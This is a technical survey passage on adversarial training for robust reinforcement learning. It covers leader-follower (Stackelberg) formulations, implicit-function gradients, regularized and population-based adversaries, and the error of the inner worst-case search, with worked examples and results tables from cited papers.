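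A guarantee for a nonlinear system requires a separate check. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a controller together with a function that acts like stored energy, as in the dissipation constraint of Zhai and colleagues. Training uses an adversarial search for states and disturbances that violate the required condition, then corrects the violations. A verification program then checks the condition over a whole region of states and a bounded set of disturbances. If the check succeeds, the guarantee holds whether or not training reached an equilibrium, but only within that region and those bounds.

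## Does treating the agent as a leader help?

The robust MDP, as defined earlier, is a leader-follower problem because the agent fixes its policy first and the worst kernel is chosen in response. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) describes the s-rectangular case this way, with nature choosing the kernel. Deployment follows the same order, as Huang, Xu and colleagues point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022). An engineer trains the policy, and the robot then meets conditions she did not choose.

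The leader-follower solution therefore remains the right target when the game has no equilibrium. With the earlier cost f = −3x² − y² + 4xy, an agent that moves first should choose x = 0 because its worst-case cost is x². The game has no equilibrium because, for any fixed y, the agent can lower the cost without limit by making x larger, so it has no best response.

### What the leader can commit to

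A leader's guarantee depends on which policies it may use. In Grand-Clément's example with a good and a bad state, the kernel determines which of two actions leads to the good state. With γ = 0.9, the two deterministic policies without memory have these returns:

| | Action 1 leads to the good state | Action 2 leads to the good state |
|---|---|---|
| **Always action 1** | 4.74 | 0 |
| **Always action 2** | 0 | 4.74 |

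A leader that must pick one of these rows guarantees 0, while one that picks an action at random in every round guarantees 2.37. If the kernel is fixed, a deterministic agent with memory can guarantee 3.84 by trying action 1 once and then keeping whichever action works. This agent guarantees nothing against an adversary that can switch kernels at every visit.

After training, a designer can lose the guarantee by deploying only the most likely action of a randomised policy. In the earlier example with one state and an unknown *p*, this lowers the worst-case return from 0.845 to 0.

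### The leader's gradient

An ordinary gradient step holds the adversary fixed, but a leader should also account for the adversary's response. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) gives the gradient that does this. Let θ be the agent's parameters, ψ the adversary's, J(θ, ψ) the agent's return and g(θ, ψ) the adversary's objective.

1. Suppose the adversary's best response to θ is ψ = r(θ), with no limit on ψ in the way. Then the slope ∂g/∂ψ is zero there.
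2. When θ changes slightly, the best response moves so that this slope stays at zero. Differentiating the condition gives g_ψθ + g_ψψ r′(θ) = 0, where the subscripts mark second derivatives. Hence r′(θ) = −g_ψψ⁻¹ g_ψθ.
3. By the chain rule, the leader's total gradient is ∂J/∂θ + r′(θ)ᵀ ∂J/∂ψ.

The second part of the total gradient, the implicit-function term, vanishes in an exactly zero-sum game. There g = −J, so the condition in step 1 also makes ∂J/∂ψ zero. An agent that faces a fully trained adversary can therefore follow its ordinary gradient and still act as a leader, as it does in the double loop for linear systems. A fixed limit on the adversary's force usually doesn't change this. If the worst push lies at the limit, a small change in the agent's policy can only move that push along the limit, where the return stays the same to first order. But the formula in step 2 no longer applies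 there, because ∂J/∂ψ need not be zero.

The implicit-function term matters when the adversary is only partly trained. In the game with f = −3x² − y² + 4xy, suppose the agent is at x = 1 and the adversary is still at y = 0. The ordinary gradient, −6x + 4y, is −6, so the agent can lower its cost against the current y by increasing x. The implicit-function term, 2(4x − 2y), is 8. Their sum is 2, which is the gradient of the worst-case cost x², so the agent moves towards 0 when it uses both terms. The sum is 2x for every y in this game, but for many other costs the correction is only approximate.

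In the game f = xy, the adversary's objective has no curvature, so g_ψψ has no inverse. Garrido-Merchán instead lets the agent anticipate one gradient step by the adversary. The agent then maximises x(y − ηx), whose gradient is y − 2ηx. With η = 0.1 and a starting distance of 0.71 from the equilibrium, 50 of these steps reduce the distance to 0.50, whereas 50 ordinary simultaneous steps increase it to 0.91.

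### Steering a regularized adversary

The implicit-function term also matters when the adversary's objective is not exactly the opposite of the agent's. Fiez and colleagues note that regularization often causes this mismatch. The agent, as leader, can then gain by steering the adversary, but it may steer the adversary away from the worst case.

Suppose a robot chooses a speed *x* and has the cost (x − 1)² + xy, where *y* is the strength of an adversary's push. The adversary maximises xy − y²/2, so its best push is y = x. The penalty y²/2 is not part of the robot's cost. A robot that ignores its influence on the adversary settles at x = ⅔. A leader takes into account that slowing down brings weaker pushes, so it minimises (x − 1)² + x² and chooses x = ½. The leader's cost in the training game is 0.50, compared with 0.56 for the robot that ignores its influence.

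Now suppose real pushes can reach a strength of ½ at any speed. The robust optimum is x = ¾, with a worst-case cost of 0.438. The leader's worst-case cost is 0.500 and the other robot's is 0.444. The leader did better in the training game but worse in the robust problem, because its policy relied on the adversary pushing less at low speeds.

### An adversary that keeps the task solvable

Huang and colleagues regularize the adversary deliberately, to stop it from making the task impossible. Their adversary maximises

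α × (−agent's return) + (1 − α) × V*(ψ),

where V*(ψ) is the highest return that any agent could get against the adversary ψ. With α = 1 this is the ordinary worst-case game. With α = ½ the adversary maximises half the agent's regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. With α = 0 it simply creates the easiest conditions.

A third learner, the oracle agent, estimates V*. Each iteration has four steps:

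1. The agent and the oracle each play a batch of runs against the current adversary.
2. The agent takes a step along an estimate of its total gradient. The method adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix it inverts, so that the inverse exists. A very large λ removes the implicit-function term and leaves the ordinary policy gradient.
3. The adversary computes the gradients g₁ and g₂ of its two goals, a lower return for the agent and a higher one for the oracle. It finds the α between 0 and 1 that makes αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ as short as possible, smooths α over time and steps along the resulting combination. The designer can also keep α fixed.
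4. The oracle trains in the new conditions until it stops improving.

The rule in step 3 gives more weight to the shorter gradient. If the two are perpendicular and g₁ is three times as long as the other, α is 0.1. If they point in opposite directions, the shortest combination is zero. Without smoothing, the adversary would then not move, because it could hurt the agent only by making the task harder for the oracle too.

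When the agent is a leader, making the adversary slightly harsher by raising α can make the agent cope worse with some disturbances. In the earlier example, a robot runs or walks carefully, and the adversary chooses between no push and a light, hard or crushing one. With α = ½, the adversary answers running with a hard push and walking with no push, so the robot earns more by walking (8 against 3). With α = 0.6, the adversary still answers running with a hard push but answers walking with a crushing one. The robot now earns 3 by running and 0 by walking, so the leader-follower solution is to run, even though walking copes better with hard pushes.

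Huang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, with five random seeds and 48 test episodes per policy. In one, the agent had to merge a car onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove in the middle lane. A zero-sum adversary that was updated three times for every agent update learned to block the lane within about 20 iterations, and the agent could only drive to the end of the ramp. With α = ½, the agent learned to enter the middle lane and then immediately move to the leftmost one. Across test levels of aggressiveness from 0 to 10, its average reward was much higher and its results varied less than those of agents trained with the zero-sum adversary or with no adversary.

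The other task was to land a spacecraft whose engines responded late. The adversary chose a new delay of 0 to 10 steps at every step, while the tests used fixed delays of 0 to 4 steps. Training with α = 0.4 or 0.5 produced the most robust agents. Agents trained with α = 0 were fragile, and those trained with α = 0.6 or 1 were too cautious. Tuning α automatically worked about as well as the best fixed values.

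The highway comparison changes both the adversary's objective and the agent's learning rule, so it can't show which change helped. On the landing task, Huang and colleagues also kept α at ½ and changed only the learning rule. The total gradient made training steadier, and the results varied less than with one or three ordinary adversary updates per agent update. This is direct evidence that the implicit-function term helps, but it comes from a single task. The term also takes a lot of computation, because an adversary with 10,000 parameters has a second-derivative matrix with 100 million entries. Huang and colleagues left faster computation to future work.

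Other researchers have used leadership to make training smoother. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) gives a team of agents the leader's gradient and reports steadier training and better performance under light perturbations. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the leader-follower structure but allows a weaker follower, because the strongest adversary distorts the agent's optimisation problem. In the class of problems it studies, ordinary training, worst-case training and this compromise all have the same optimal robust policy, so weakening the adversary makes that policy easier to reach without changing which policy is optimal, unlike in the example with the robot's speed.

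### Making the follower faster

Timescale separation avoids second derivatives by giving the adversary larger steps or more updates than the agent. In a zero-sum game, if the adversary stays close to its best response, the agent's ordinary gradient is close to the leader's gradient.

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) shows that a finite ratio of step sizes is enough near a given leader-follower solution. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, work out how large the ratio must be. It depends on κ = L/μ, where *L* bounds the curvature of the cost near the solution and μ is the smallest curvature in the adversary's parameters. Their hardest case is

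f = −(μ/2)y² + Lxy − (L/2)x².

The agent's curvature pushes the system away from the solution at a rate proportional to *L*, and the adversary's curvature pulls it back at a rate proportional to μ times the step-size ratio. Training fails for every step size if the step-size ratio is κ or less. In general, a ratio of 2κ is enough for training to succeed if it starts close to the solution.

A larger ratio slows the agent. Above 2κ, the number of gradient evaluations grows in proportion to the ratio. For κ = 100, a ratio of 200 is enough, while a ratio of κ² = 10,000, the scale recommended in an earlier analysis, needs about 50 times as many evaluations. In reinforcement learning, each evaluation requires a batch of simulated runs. If the adversary has an almost flat direction in its parameters, μ is small and the required ratio is very large.

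If the objective is completely flat in some direction, ordinary gradient steps can fail to reach some leader-follower solutions, even with a faster adversary. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) combines unequal step sizes with the extragradient method to find such solutions. For neural networks in general, the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls convergence from a starting point near a solution the best one can hope for.

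### When the order of moves makes no difference

In some games the agent loses nothing by moving first, even with a deterministic policy. Plaksin and Kalev (2024), in *Zero-Sum Positional Differential Games as a Framework for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a condition from the theory of continuous-time games. Let the state change at the rate f(x, u, v), where *u* is the agent's action and *v* the adversary's, and let ℓ(x, u, v) be the agent's cost per unit of time. Isaacs's condition requires that

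min over u of max over v of [ s·f + ℓ ] = max over v of min over u of [ s·f + ℓ ]

for every state *x* and every vector *s*, at all times. In the solution, *s* is the gradient of the remaining cost, so the bracket measures how fast the total cost is rising. The condition holds whenever the players' effects simply add up, as motor torques and outside pushes typically do, because each player then optimises a separate term.

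Under this condition and standard smoothness assumptions, neither player gains by seeing the other's current action. The bracing game is different because the robot has only one move. In continuous time, the agent can correct a bad action almost at once, so the adversary's advantage lasts only an instant.

Simulators work in discrete steps, which give whoever moves second a small advantage. Suppose f = u + v, each action is −1 or 1, and the agent minimizes the final x² while the adversary maximizes it. If x = 0 with one step of length Δ left, an adversary that sees the agent's action matches it, and the final x² is 4Δ². An agent that sees the adversary's action cancels it, and the final x² is 0. The difference is 0.16 for Δ = 0.2 and 0.0016 for Δ = 0.02.

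If the Isaacs condition fails, shortening the steps doesn't remove the advantage of moving second. With f = cos(u + v), where both angles range from −π to π, the player who moves second can always set the speed to 1 or −1. *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition* (2015) notes that a suitable kind of mixed strategy removes this advantage in such games.

The players must also be able to react to the state. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, point out that even under Isaacs's condition, the order can matter if the players commit to whole schedules of actions. For instance, suppose x starts at 0 and changes at rate f = u + v for one second, where the agent's action u and the adversary's action v are each between −1 and 1. An agent that commits to its schedule first can guarantee only that the final x² is at most 1, while one that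 knows the adversary's schedule can cancel it and keep the final x² at 0.

Plaksin and Kalev use the condition to train one network for both players. They prove that, if the value function is smooth and the time steps are short, a single function Q(t, x, u, v) nearly satisfies the Bellman equations for both orders of play. The network's training target averages the values from the two orders. A second version splits Q into one part for each player, which is valid when the players' effects are additive.

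Plaksin and Kalev compared eight algorithms on eight games, with five training runs each. After every run they froze one player, trained new opponents against it with six learning algorithms, and kept the most damaging result. The two versions with a shared Q did best in all eight games, while RARL was among the worst three algorithms. Another algorithm, which treated the agent as a leader by showing its action to the adversary, did worse in six of the eight games than one that hid the action and trained a separate Q for each player. However, it had only half as many training steps per player, which Plaksin and Kalev think mattered more than knowing the opponent's action. Their tests cover new disturbances but not changes in mass or friction.

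## What if the adversary has not found the worst disturbance?

In the inner problem, the policy is fixed and the adversary looks for the disturbance that lowers the return most. The inner error is the return under the disturbance it finds minus the worst-case return. This error can't be negative, because no disturbance in the set gives a return below the worst case. An under-trained adversary therefore makes a policy look safer than it is.

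### Why training favours policies with large errors

Suppose training compares two policies:

| | Return found by the adversary | True worst-case return | Inner error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| **Policy B** | 75 | 40 | 35 |

Training keeps B, which seems to be better by 13 but is actually worse by 20.

As with picking the best of several noisy test scores, picking the highest reported return favours policies whose weaknesses the adversary has missed.

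Gradient training has the same bias. In the earlier example with the cost 0.2xy − cos y, the agent appeared to improve because it moved to a place where the adversary did not find the worst disturbance.

### How much the error can cost

Let W(π) be the true worst-case return of a policy and F(π) the return that the adversary found. Let π* be the robust optimum and π̂ the policy with the highest F. If every inner error is at most ε, then

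W(π̂) ≥ F(π̂) − ε ≥ F(π*) − ε ≥ W(π*) − ε.

The first step uses the bound on the error, the second holds because π̂ has the highest found return, and the third holds because a found return is never below the true worst case. The worst-case return of π̂ is therefore within ε of the robust optimum. If training finds a policy whose F is only within δ of the highest, the loss is at most ε + δ.

The proof uses the error bound only for the chosen policy, so the designer can concentrate the search on whichever policy currently leads. In the example, a longer search against B would lower its found return from 75 towards 40. Once it drops below 62, A leads and the designer searches harder against A. The designer can stop searching against B, because its true worst-case return can't be higher than the return the adversary has already found.

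### Computing the worst case in small problems

If the uncertainty set is s-rectangular and the agent's memoryless policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP. The adversary's reward at each step is minus the agent's expected reward, and an optimal strategy that makes one choice per state is a worst kernel for the agent's policy. The uncertainty set must be compact but needn't be convex.

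Value iteration solves this MDP. It starts from any guess v₀ and repeats

vₜ₊₁(s) = min over P_s in 𝒫_s of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γvₜ(s′) ].

As with the robust Bellman equation, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so *t* passes multiply it by at most γᵗ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and v₀ = 0, the starting error is at most 1/(1 − γ). Then 66 passes are enough to bring the error below 0.01 when γ = 0.9, and 917 are enough when γ = 0.99.

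When no reward is negative, starting from zero also means that a pass never lowers the value estimates, so they approach the true worst-case values from below. Stopping early then understates the policy's worst-case return, whereas stopping a search for the worst disturbance early overstates it.

The earlier one-state example with an unknown *p* shows that an estimate of the worst-case return can be too high or too low. Suppose the agent picks its two actions with equal probability. The true worst-case return is ⅔, at *p* = 1. An adversary that stops searching at *p* = ½ gives a return of 1, so its inner error is ⅓. Value iteration gives 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and 0.664, approaching ⅔ from below.

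Alternatively, policy iteration approaches the worst-case values from above. It starts with any kernel in the set, computes the agent's exact values under that kernel, and then switches every state to the rows that are worst given those values. Its error bound also shrinks by a factor of γ per round.

To train the agent, the designer needs the worst kernel as well as its value. Grand-Clément shows that if the values are within ε of the truth, the kernel that minimises the right-hand side may give values off by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 18ε for γ = 0.9 and 198ε for γ = 0.99. The values therefore need to be more accurate than the kernel has to be.

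These methods need a table of all states and a way to minimise over each 𝒫_s. A walking robot has too many states for such a table, and without rectangularity the inner problem is NP-hard in general.

### Tightening the search as training proceeds

The worst kernel changes with the policy, so training has to solve the inner problem again and again. Solving it almost exactly every time wastes computation early on, but a persistent error can send the agent round in a loop. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, start with a loose tolerance and tighten it:

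1. Search for a kernel whose return is within εₜ of the current policy's worst case.
2. Take one gradient step to improve the policy against that kernel.
3. Reduce the tolerance so that εₜ₊₁ ≤ γεₜ, and go back to step 1.
4. After *T* rounds, return the policy with the best reported worst case.

They prove that the result is within ε of the robust optimum if *T* is at least proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes up to 16 times as many rounds. The theorem assumes that the policy is a table of action probabilities and that the starting distribution gives every state nonzero probability. It covers any compact uncertainty set, rectangular or not, as long as some method supplies the kernels in step 1.

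For convex rectangular sets, Wang and colleagues find near-worst kernels by taking gradient steps on the kernel itself. The return isn't convex in the kernel, but they prove that this search cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. Their bound on the number of steps needed to reach a tolerance of εₜ is proportional to 1/εₜ². If the tolerance shrinks by a factor of γ = 0.9 each round, then after 100 rounds it is about 38,000 times smaller than at the start, and the bound is about 1.4 billion times larger. Value iteration needs only about one more pass each round than in the round before.

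Step 4 also needs care, because it compares reports made at different tolerances. The theorem allows a starting tolerance of up to √T, or 100 for 10,000 rounds. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy's total cost exceeds 10, so the first search may stop at any kernel. An early policy could then be chosen because of its large inner error, as B was. The designer can avoid this by re-evaluating every candidate at the final tolerance before choosing.

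Wang and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated MDPs of three sizes, 50 of each size. Its error compared with exact robust value iteration fell towards zero. They also tested it on an inventory problem, describing the kernel with a few adjustable parameters instead of a full table of probabilities. The resulting policy had a much better worst case than one trained without an adversary. The convergence proof for the inner search covers only the full table, so the evidence for the parameterized kernel is experimental.

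*Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the approach by proving global convergence for softmax policies, the usual way for neural networks to represent the probabilities of discrete actions. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) also trains an adversary by gradient steps on the kernel, but with the aim of making estimates of a policy's return as noisy as possible. The method can use runs from one fixed simulator by reweighting them to represent other kernels.

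### A formula for the worst kernel

For some sets, a formula gives the worst kernel directly. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study the same ball-shaped sets for which a penalty replaces the adversary. With a separate radius β_sa for each state-action pair and errors measured by the root of the sum of squares, the worst row is

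P(s′|s, a) = P₀(s′|s, a) − β_sa (v(s′) − v̄)/κ(v).

P₀ is the simulator's kernel, *v* contains the policy's worst-case values, v̄ is their mean and κ(v) is their spread, as defined earlier. The adversary moves probability from states with above-average values to states with below-average values. It uses the same pattern in every row but varies the amount.

For an s-rectangular ball, the change in each row also contains the factor π(a|s)/‖π_s‖, so the adversary concentrates on the actions that the agent takes most often.

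Value iteration must still compute the values *v*, but each pass now needs only the penalty formula. For *S* states and *A* actions, the computation grows as S²A, the same as without an adversary. With general convex optimisation, it grows as S⁴A for sa-rectangular sets and S⁴A³ for s-rectangular ones. For 100 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000 times and a million times as much computation, respectively, ignoring constants. Kumar and colleagues report that their updates were about a hundred times faster in experiments than earlier robust gradient methods.

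The formula allows negative probabilities. In the earlier example with two states, the adversary moves about 0.07 of probability away from the better one. If that state has a probability of only 0.05 in the simulator, the result is −0.02. Kumar and colleagues accept that the set may then include absurd models and make the policy too cautious. This is the opposite of the usual inner error, because the adversary finds a "worst case" that no real system could produce.

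Learning from simulated runs alone is also difficult, because part of the gradient depends on runs that start from a distribution with negative weights. Kumar and colleagues leave open how to estimate that part without bias.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate radius for each row with one budget for the whole kernel, so the adversary can't make every row as bad as possible at once. The paper divides this uncertainty set into infinitely many sa-rectangular balls, one for each way of sharing the budget among the rows. In every ball the worst kernel follows the formula above, so the adversary only has to choose how to share the budget and one pattern of change that applies to all rows. The general hardness proof doesn't apply to these sets, and the resulting algorithms did much better than brute-force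 search. The algorithms still require a radius small enough to keep all probabilities valid.

With neural networks, the adversary can also be derived from the agent's own value estimates, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* does for false observations. With a KL penalty, a formula gives the adversary's best response from the agent's value function, so the method doesn't have to train an adversary on its own rewards. The adversary therefore doesn't lag behind the agent, but its response is only as accurate as the value estimates.

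### Tracking several candidates

A gradient search can settle on a disturbance that is only locally the worst, so Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues track several candidates at once in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022).

The M2TD3 method deals with physical parameters, such as masses, that stay fixed during a run. Its critic takes these parameters as an input, so the method can calculate how the estimated return changes with them. At each update, M2TD3 finds the candidate set of parameter values with the lowest estimated return, then adjusts that candidate to lower the return further and adjusts the agent to raise it. It replaces a candidate with a random new one if the candidate is too close to another or is rarely the worst. After an initial phase with random parameters, training runs use values near the candidates, which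 helps keep the critic accurate there.

On a balancing task with unknown pole mass, the average worst-case score over ten runs was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors were about 90 to 130, so the gain from one to ten is clearer than the gain from one to five or from five to ten. When Tanabe and colleagues stopped replacing candidates that were rarely the worst, five candidates scored only 541, so extra candidates seem to help only if such candidates are replaced.

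Tanabe and colleagues tested their method, M2TD3, on 19 simulated control tasks. A version of it that used the same underlying learning algorithm as RARL had a better worst-case score than RARL on all 19. M2TD3 itself also beat training on random parameters on 13 tasks, but it lost to random parameters on both tasks with deliberately small uncertainty sets. On the small HalfCheetah set, for example, it scored 5,270 against 6,760. So a policy with a better worst case existed, and M2TD3, which has no convergence guarantee, failed to find it.

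Tanabe and colleagues computed the scores by testing ten values of each parameter, or 1,000 combinations for three parameters, and taking the lowest average return. A worse combination could lie between the tested values.

### Training a herd of adversaries

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, prove that a large enough herd, or group, of fixed adversaries can keep the inner error small. They define the distance between two adversaries as the largest difference, over all agent policies, between a policy's returns against the two. They then build a herd whose members are all more than ε apart, adding adversaries until every other adversary is within ε of a member. The worst adversary for any policy is then within ε of a herd member, so taking the lowest return over the herd gives an inner error of at most ε for every policy.

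By the theorem, such a herd has at least r/ε members, where *r* is the largest distance between two adversaries. This is only a lower bound, though Dong and colleagues treat it as roughly the number needed. Suppose there are ten policies and the adversary can set each policy's return separately between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10, but a herd built this way has at least 5¹⁰ members, or about 9.8 million.

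A second theorem covers a herd of *m* adversaries drawn at random. If a share *q* of possible adversaries bring the return within ε of the worst case, the chance that the herd contains none of them is (1 − q)ᵐ. For q = 1%, 299 draws reduce this chance to below 5%. But the theorem applies to one fixed policy. An agent trained against the herd can learn a policy that does well only because the herd lacks certain adversaries, so the guarantee holds for the final policy only if the designer draws a new herd after training.

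Dong and colleagues say that the first kind of herd is intractable to build and that the constants in the second theorem are hard to estimate. In practice they train ten adversaries, updating only the three that currently do the most damage, and train the agent on its average return against those three. Neither theorem covers this version. The average can also exceed the lowest of the three returns, so the agent is no longer trained to maximize its worst-case return.

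The table shows normalised returns against newly trained adversaries. Dong and colleagues used both trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), as in the original RARL, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common alternative that also limits the size of each update.

| Task | TRPO, one adversary | TRPO, herd | PPO, one adversary | PPO, herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
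| HalfCheetah | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Walker2d | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The herd did better than a single adversary in five of the six comparisons and equally well in the sixth, PPO on Hopper. Results varied widely, with a spread of 0.43 for the herd on HalfCheetah with PPO. Updating all ten adversaries instead of the worst three lowered the TRPO score on Hopper from 0.84 to 0.63, so the number of adversaries alone doesn't explain the gain.

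### What a failed search shows

Every disturbance an adversary finds puts an upper limit on the worst-case return. If one disturbance reduces a policy's return to 62, the worst case is 62 or lower. A single disturbance that gives 40 disproves a claim that the policy always gets at least 50. But a search that finds nothing below 62 doesn't prove that the policy always gets at least 62, however long it runs, because it may never have tried the worst disturbance.

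Even the upper limit on the worst-case return is uncertain when it is an average over a few noisy runs. The lowest of many such averages tends to be too low, so the designer should run the worst disturbance found again with new random seeds before reporting its return.

Random search supports a weaker claim. If 299 randomly drawn disturbances all leave the return at 62 or above, the designer can be 95% confident that less than 1% of disturbances drawn in the same way would push it below 62. The test doesn't limit how far below 62 those disturbances could push the return.

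A guarantee needs a lower bound on the worst-case return, which value iteration can give in small problems. A grid of tests can also give one if the designer knows how fast the return can change. Suppose friction ranges from 0.6 to 1.1 and the return changes by at most 100 per unit of friction. With ten evenly spaced tests, every friction value is within about 0.028 of a tested one, so the true worst case is at most 2.8 below the lowest exact return on the grid. For a walking robot, a small change in friction can turn a step into a fall, so the designer may have no useful limit on how fast the return changes.

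## When does the agent need more than one adversary?

Several adversaries can search for the worst disturbance more thoroughly than one, as in adversarial herding. They may also help when a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies but none in which each player sticks to one policy. How much this matters for robustness depends on which policies the players may use and on how well training solves the inner problem.

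### Games without a pure equilibrium

In a pure equilibrium, each player uses a single policy. Such an equilibrium always exists for compact, convex s-rectangular sets if the agent can choose any distribution over actions in each state. Neural networks for continuous control can usually represent only some of these distributions. A deterministic network outputs one action, and a Gaussian network outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution.

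In the earlier one-state game of Tessler and colleagues, no pair of deterministic policies is stable. The reward is (0.9a + 0.1b)², where *a* is the agent's action and *b* the adversary's. Against b = −1, the agent's best reply is a = −1. The adversary then switches to b = 1, the agent to a = 1, and the adversary back to b = −1. A deterministic agent can guarantee only 0.64, but it could always get at least 0.81 if it saw *b* first. The gap is wider against a stronger adversary. If the two actions have equal weight, a deterministic agent can guarantee only 0, whereas tossing a fair coin between −1 and 1 guarantees 0.25.

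A Gaussian network with a fixed spread σ has the same problem. If the simulator doesn't clip the network's actions, the noise adds 0.81σ² to the expected reward regardless of the mean and the adversary's action, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.81 remains. If the network can widen the spread and the simulator clips actions to the allowed range, a very wide Gaussian approximates the coin toss.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) gives an example with two possible kernels, in which the aim is to improve on an existing policy. No deterministic policy improves on it under both kernels, but a randomised policy does.

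Mixing over whole policies restores an equilibrium. Let the agent draw its policy π from a distribution *p* and the adversary draw its policy ν from a distribution *q*. The expected return is

f(p, q) = E[ J(π, ν) ], with π drawn from p and ν from q,

where J(π, ν) is the return when π meets ν. This is linear in *p* when *q* is fixed and linear in *q* when *p* is fixed. Sion's theorem therefore applies even if the return is not concave in the agent's network parameters, as long as the parameters stay within compact sets and the return depends on them continuously.

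### Why convex rectangular sets need no mixtures

If the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular, the adversary gains nothing by mixing. The earlier averaging argument for the simultaneous-move game covers an adversary that draws a new kernel at every visit to a state.

If the adversary draws one kernel at random for the whole run, the plain average of the kernels can give a different return. Suppose a task has two steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent earns 1 if both succeed. Drawing p = 0 or p = 1 with equal probability gives an expected return of ½, but the plain average, p = ½ at both steps, gives only ¼. To match the mixture, a single kernel must average the original kernels at each state, weighting each by how often it leads to that state. The agent reaches the second step only if p = 1 was drawn, so the matching kernel has p = ½ at the first step and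 p = 1 at the second. A convex s-rectangular set contains this kernel too.

These weights depend on the agent's policy, so a single averaged kernel may not match the mixture against every policy. But the equilibrium policy guarantees at least the equilibrium value against every kernel in the set, and so against any mixture of them. No agent policy or mixture of policies can exceed that value against the equilibrium kernel.

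This reasoning does not carry over to an unknown coefficient that stays fixed and affects several states. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) notes that in an ordinary MDP, a memoryless policy that randomises at each step can match any mixture of deterministic policies. With uncertain parameters, a single randomised policy may not match the mixture, and may then guarantee less.

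### The robot that leans into the wind

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, use the example of a robot walking east to explain the case for several adversaries. An adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north during training, the robot learns to lean north. When the wind stops or turns, the robot still leans north and may fall over.

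Gaussian noise in the adversary's policy does not help much. The wind is still predictable if the noise is small, and the gusts tend to cancel if it is large. A hundred gusts of size 1 in random directions typically add up to about 10, while a steady wind of size 1 adds up to 100. The robot therefore never trains against a strong, steady wind that might come from either side.

Their remedy, which they call RAP, is to train against a population of adversaries:

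1. Give the agent and *n* adversaries separate networks with random starting weights.
2. At the start of each run, draw one adversary, with equal probability for each. It disturbs the agent for the whole run.
3. After a batch of runs, update the agent on all of them and each adversary only on the runs in which it took part.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

Nothing in the reward encourages the adversaries to be different, so they differ only because of their random starting weights and the noise in their gradients.

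### The swap test

Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether agents overfit to their adversaries by pairing each agent with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against their own but extremely poorly against the others. Agents trained against three adversaries did well in almost all pairings.

A large drop in score after a swap proves that at least one of the two runs did not reach an equilibrium. If both had reached equilibria of the same game, with value *v*, the first agent would get at least *v* against any adversary, and the second adversary would hold any agent to at most *v*. The swapped pair would therefore score exactly *v*.

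A good result is harder to interpret, because the three-adversary scores are averages over all three opponents and can hide one damaging adversary. The adversaries could also be weaker, since each has only a third of the training runs. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and point to their tests without adversaries, where the agents trained against populations also did better.

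The swap test needs no further training, but it uses only adversaries trained against other agents. Training a new adversary against the frozen agent, as Wu and colleagues did, is usually a harder test. The driving study *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also swapped adversaries between methods, and found that cars trained with the baseline methods often coped with attacks from their own training adversaries but did worse against unfamiliar ones.

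### What the population achieved

The tests used three simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The adversary added up to 0.25 to each motor command, and the agent's own commands ranged from −1 to 1. The simulator clipped the two separately, so the agent couldn't cancel the disturbance by setting its own commands to the limit. Every method trained for 700 rounds of 100,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation.

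Vinitsky and colleagues chose training settings by the average score over a grid of torso masses and frictions. They then trained ten agents per method and ran eight held-out tests, in which some body parts or the floor had the highest friction in the range and everything else had the lowest. For comparison, they also trained agents on random masses and frictions from the tuning range. The table gives average rewards:

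| Training method | Hopper, tuning | Hopper, held-out | HalfCheetah, tuning | HalfCheetah, held-out | Ant, tuning | Ant, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1,182 | 472 | 5,659 | 5,592 | 6,336 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 1,094 | 913 | 5,593 | 5,664 | 6,349 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 | 1,598 | 5,912 | 6,046 | 6,432 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 | 1,565 | 6,323 | 6,406 | 6,438 | 3,203 |
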